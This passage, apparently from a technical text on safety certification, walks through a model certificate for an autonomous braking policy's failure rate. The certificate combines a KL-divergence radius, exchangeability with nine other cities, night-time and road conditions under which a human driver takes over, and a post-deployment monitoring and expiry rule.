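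It therefore makes sense to use both: named conditions for what operators can check, and a radius for the remaining differences. The conditions can also support the comparison with other cities. Suppose between 10% and 30% of episodes in the nine other cities were at night. The city with 40% is then visibly different, so the exchangeability argument does not apply to it. A limit of 30% excludes that city, even though the policy's failure rate there is within budget.

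### A model certificate

The certificate below is for another city, where 25% of episodes take place at night. It keeps the claims about the log, the ambiguity set and the deployment separate.

> This certificate concerns our braking policy's failure rate, the share of episodes that end in failure, in the next city where we plan to use it. Every failure counts once, however serious, so this certificate does not limit the rate of injuries. In the logged city, 100 of 2,000 episodes ended in failure. With 95% confidence, the failure rate there is at most 5.8%, assuming that the episodes were independent and that we fixed the policy before examining the log. With the same confidence, the failure rate is at most 9.8% in any city within a KL divergence of 0.0121 nats of the logged city, measured per episode on success and failure only. Our budget is 10%. The radius of 0.0121 is the largest distance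 from the logged city to nine other cities where the policy has run, with failure rates from 2% to 8.5%. The transport authority chose this rule before anyone had computed a worst-case failure rate. If the next city is exchangeable with those nine, the chance that we issue this certificate and the failure rate then exceeds 9.8% is at most 15%, of which 5% allows for the finite log and 10% for a shift beyond the radius. About half of the policies that we assess pass, so for a policy that has passed, the chance could be as high as 30%. We know of no important difference between the next city and the nine, but we cannot prove that there is none. If there is one, we can give no probability. The policy may run only while at most 30% of episodes take place at night, the roads are free of snow and ice, and the brakes have passed an inspection in the last six months. If any of these conditions fails,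 a human driver takes over. The bound reaches our budget at a radius of 0.0134. A fault that doubled the failure rate would be a shift of about 0.021, which this certificate does not cover. We will count failures after the first 200 episodes and withdraw the policy if there are 28 or more. This check would almost certainly detect a failure rate of 20%, but it would miss a rate of 12% more than three times in four. This certificate expires after 2,000 episodes, and we will then assess the policy again using the new city's log.
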